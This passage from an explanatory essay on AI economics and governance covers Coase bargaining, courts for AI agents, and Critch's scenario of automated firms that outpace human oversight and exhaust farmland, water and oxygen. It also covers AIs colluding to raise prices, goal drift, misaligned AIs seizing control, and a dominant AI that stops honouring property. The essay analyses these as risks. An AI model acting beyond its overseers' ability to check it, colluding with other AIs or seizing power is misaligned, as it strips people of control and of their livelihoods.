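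The name refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people would reach an efficient arrangement whoever held the legal rights at the start. Suppose a factory's noise does a neighbour harm worth 30, and quieter machines would cost 20. If the neighbour has a right to quiet, the factory buys the machines. If the factory has a right to make noise, the neighbour pays it at least 20 to buy them. The noise stops in both cases, but the neighbour is at least 20 poorer in the second. So even when bargaining is cheap, the starting rights still determine much of who gains, which matters a great deal to people whose only income comes from their property.

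Easy contracting would also weaken Dai's case for merging, which depends on the overheads of trade. If agents and courts cut these overheads to almost nothing, AIs would lose little by keeping separate goals, and they would have reason to keep the courts running.

AIs might need courts more than people do. Wyse and colleagues note that anyone can start or delete an AI agent at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to protect. The lack of a reputation matters most when one side has to act long before the other, such as when a customer pays a builder for a house that will take a year to finish.

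But a court enforces lopsided terms as readily as fair ones. When Wyse and colleagues tested their points contract on boards where only one player needed help, 39 per cent of the agreements gave points to one side alone. When the stronger player made a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it came out 7.4 points ahead on average.

### Companies that crowd people out

An economy without war or theft can still become unlivable for people. In a scenario Critch describes, companies hand their management to AI because automated firms make decisions and deals faster. Automated firms in construction, materials, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with one another, until they can operate together without any outside company. Their human board members can no longer tell whether the firms serve people or merely keep them content. Eventually the firms use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and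 oxygen, which people need but machines do not. By then people depend on the firms too heavily to stop them.

Critch blames competition in this story, in which no AI sets out to attack anyone. Competition rewards the companies that produce the most, regardless of who runs them or what they want.

Several readers objected that the story works only if the AIs are misaligned in the ordinary way. A company whose AI served its shareholders faithfully would also automate and compete, they argued, but it would then spend the proceeds on the shareholders. If food or water ran short, its AI would work to secure them and tell the board openly what was going wrong.

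Critch replied that the boards themselves would have ordered their AIs to act too fast for anyone to follow, because every rival was doing the same. Each board would prefer everyone to slow down, but slowing down alone would leave it too far behind its rivals. Another participant pointed out that a company tries to raise the value of its shares, which is not the same as benefiting its shareholders, since they may live in a town that its factory poisons.

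A small example supports Critch's point. Ten companies share a river, and each can save 10 by polluting it. Each polluter does 30 of damage, spread equally over the owners of all ten companies. If one company pollutes alone, its owners save 10 and suffer 3, so an AI that serves them faithfully will pollute. If all ten pollute, each group of owners saves 10 and suffers 30. AIs that serve their owners faithfully can therefore produce a result that none of the owners wants.

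The two sides also disagree about how much a company loses by looking after people. Critch accepts that the cost of supporting people is tiny in the long run, but thinks that companies which ignored human values would pull ahead early on. Suppose one company reinvests everything and grows by 20 per cent a year, while another spends a hundredth of its profits on people and so grows by 19.8 per cent. After 30 years, the second is 95 per cent as large as the first. But a third company that waits for people to approve its decisions, and so grows by only 15 per cent a year, ends up 28 per cent as large as the first.

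If the ten companies' AIs were built to cooperate, they could sign an enforceable agreement to keep the river clean, and the boards could agree that no AI will act faster than people can check. Companies with cooperative AIs would gain from such deals, so competition might favour them. One reader of Critch's story added that building cooperative AIs may need no separate research, because if developers can make an AI serve its owner faithfully, that AI has good reason to make itself a better partner or to design a successor that is. Critch thinks progress on bargaining and fairness between AIs would do more to save people than progress on alignment.

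But a contract binds only those who sign it. If nine companies agree to keep the river clean, the tenth can still gain 7 for its owners by polluting. A law can bind the tenth company too, unless that company can move to a country that allows pollution. Lawmakers would also have to watch the companies' other agreements, since AIs that can agree to limit pollution can also agree to raise prices.

### One dominant AI or many

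Hanson's proposal assumes that many AIs exist. If a single AI controls everything, property rights last only as long as it chooses to honour them, and people depend entirely on its values. Developers also get only one chance to get those values right. With many AIs of similar power, an error in one need not be fatal, and developers can correct it in the next.

But a world of many AIs can also become more dangerous over time. AIs that keep learning from one another may gradually change their goals, and most changes would move those goals further from what people want. Strong defences against hacking would make it harder for a misaligned AI to seize control, but they would also stop a well-meaning AI from disabling it.

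A lawful economy could also end up with a single owner. If Dai is right that a company run by copies of one AI could grow far larger than any today, it might buy all its rivals. Once no rival could threaten it, it would no longer need courts to protect its property and could stop respecting other people's. For this reason, a commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* argued that any law shared with robots must include effective ways to prevent the centralisation of power. A limit on how much one AI may own would have to come early, while the courts could still enforce it against the largest owner.
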